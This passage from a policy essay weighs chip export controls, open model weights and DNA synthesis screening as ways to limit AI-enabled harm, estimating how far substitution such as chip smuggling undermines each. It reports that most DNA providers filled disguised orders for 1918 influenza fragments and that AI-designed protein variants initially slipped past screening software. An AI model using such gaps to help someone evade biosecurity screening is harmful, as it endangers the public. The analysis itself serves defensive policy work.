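The heroin evidence partly supports this. Evans and colleagues divided the states by how much oxycodone people had used and how available heroin seemed, judging by earlier heroin deaths. After the reformulation, combined opioid and heroin deaths grew more slowly in states with high oxycodone use but little heroin, but not in states with plenty of both. The new pill probably saved lives where heroin, the dangerous substitute, was hard to find.

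The argument applies well to chips. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make Chinese companies pay 60% more for compute. If the higher price cut their compute use by a quarter, harm would fall unless k rose above 1.33. The lack of repairs for smuggled chips may also lower k.

But moving from rented to smuggled chips also makes the activity harder to see. A rental company knows its customer, at least on paper, whereas smugglers often hide the real buyer behind shell companies. If the November 2026 limits end all renting and smuggling replaces a fifth of the lost compute, k would have to exceed 5 for the rule to backfire, which seems unlikely. If smuggling replaced four-fifths, k would only have to exceed 1.25.

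Open weights don't fit this pattern well. They are free to download, and anyone can get them without dealing with a criminal. Heroin was similar in one respect, since Evans and colleagues describe it as cheap and readily available. The harm from open models is limited mainly because they lag behind the best closed ones.

Even so, the attackers in Anthropic's report chose a monitored service although open models were available. Some may not have expected to be caught, but others probably found Claude better or more convenient. Forcing them onto open models would have hindered them somewhat, at least at first.

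### Harms that need many chips

The effect of a chip control on harm depends on how much compute the harm requires. Training a leading model takes a large cluster, and so does using a finished model on a whole population. Suppose a government wants a model to read 10,000 tokens a day of messages and call transcripts from each of 100 million people, or a trillion tokens a day in total. If one H100 can process 1,000 tokens a second, the government needs about 12,000 of them running day and night.

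A person who wants help with a single attack needs far less. Five H100s can run GLM-5.3, and renting them for a day would cost $360 at an illustrative $3 an hour each. The table gives rough orders of magnitude.

| User and purpose | Compute needed | Likely effect of chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| State or company training a leading model | Tens of thousands of chips or more | Large |
| State monitoring a population | Thousands of chips | Substantial |
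| Criminal group attacking many targets at once | Tens or hundreds of chips | Small |
| One person using an existing open model | A few chips for hours or days | Almost none |

For the last two groups, q stays close to 1. Chatham House adds that smaller models are becoming more useful for specific tasks, which should further reduce the compute a small group needs.

Chip controls can affect such a group indirectly, by delaying the model it will eventually download. A chip shortage in China may delay dangerous open weights for everyone, but at present it could do so by only about three months, because the best American open model is about that far behind the best Chinese one. A longer delay would require American companies to also withhold their weights.

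Lowering the November 2026 rule's threshold far enough to catch a user with five chips would itself cause harm. Governments can monitor uranium at the few plants that handle it without watching the people who use nuclear electricity. AI chips, by contrast, are general-purpose tools, so a control strict enough to find every small misuse would have to inspect the work of a huge number of lawful users, and would give whoever ran it considerable power over them. The q × k test leaves out these harms, which a government would have to add to the harm that remains.

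Chatham House recommends several layers of control instead of relying on chips alone. Governments would set compute thresholds for training, limit who can query powerful models and on what scale, and verify the identity of cloud customers. A company training a large model on rented chips would face more than one of these controls. Someone running a downloaded model on their own hardware would avoid the query limits and identity checks, and wouldn't need to train anything, so the compute thresholds wouldn't apply either.

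### Screening DNA orders

Some harms require a physical step that a model cannot perform. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic has blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and tightened the biology safeguards on its latest models. A person who got help with such research from an open model would still have to make the organism or toxin. That often means ordering synthetic DNA from a specialised company, which makes it from a sequence the customer provides.

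Many companies that sell synthetic DNA compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. This screening is much closer to the harm than a restriction on chips or weights. It works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or a textbook, so switching models doesn't avoid it.

In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 providers had filled their disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. At that rate, q is about 0.95 on the first attempt. A buyer whom one company turns away can also try another, so a few careless companies can make the others' refusals ineffective.

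AI may make screening harder by designing proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, tested this in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. They used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, without making any, and ran the sequences through four screening programs. The programs missed many, but after developers updated the programs, they caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

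The two results concern different weaknesses. Developers can improve the software fairly quickly once they know what it misses, but better software doesn't help if a company doesn't run it or ignores its warnings. If every company screened and caught 97% of dangerous orders, q would be about 0.03 for a single attempt, and k would have to exceed 33 for the control to backfire. Real attackers' orders may be easier or harder to detect than the test sequences, and attackers could instead make DNA with machines in their own laboratories.

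Refused orders would also be more useful if companies reported them, because a refusal alone mainly sends the buyer to another company. With reporting, the police would have ten chances to notice a buyer who tried ten companies, much as they noticed the Texas student when a chemical supplier reported his order.

Screening DNA orders covers only harms that depend on synthetic DNA. A hacker with an open model doesn't need to order anything that could be screened, so the nearest equivalent safeguard is to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.
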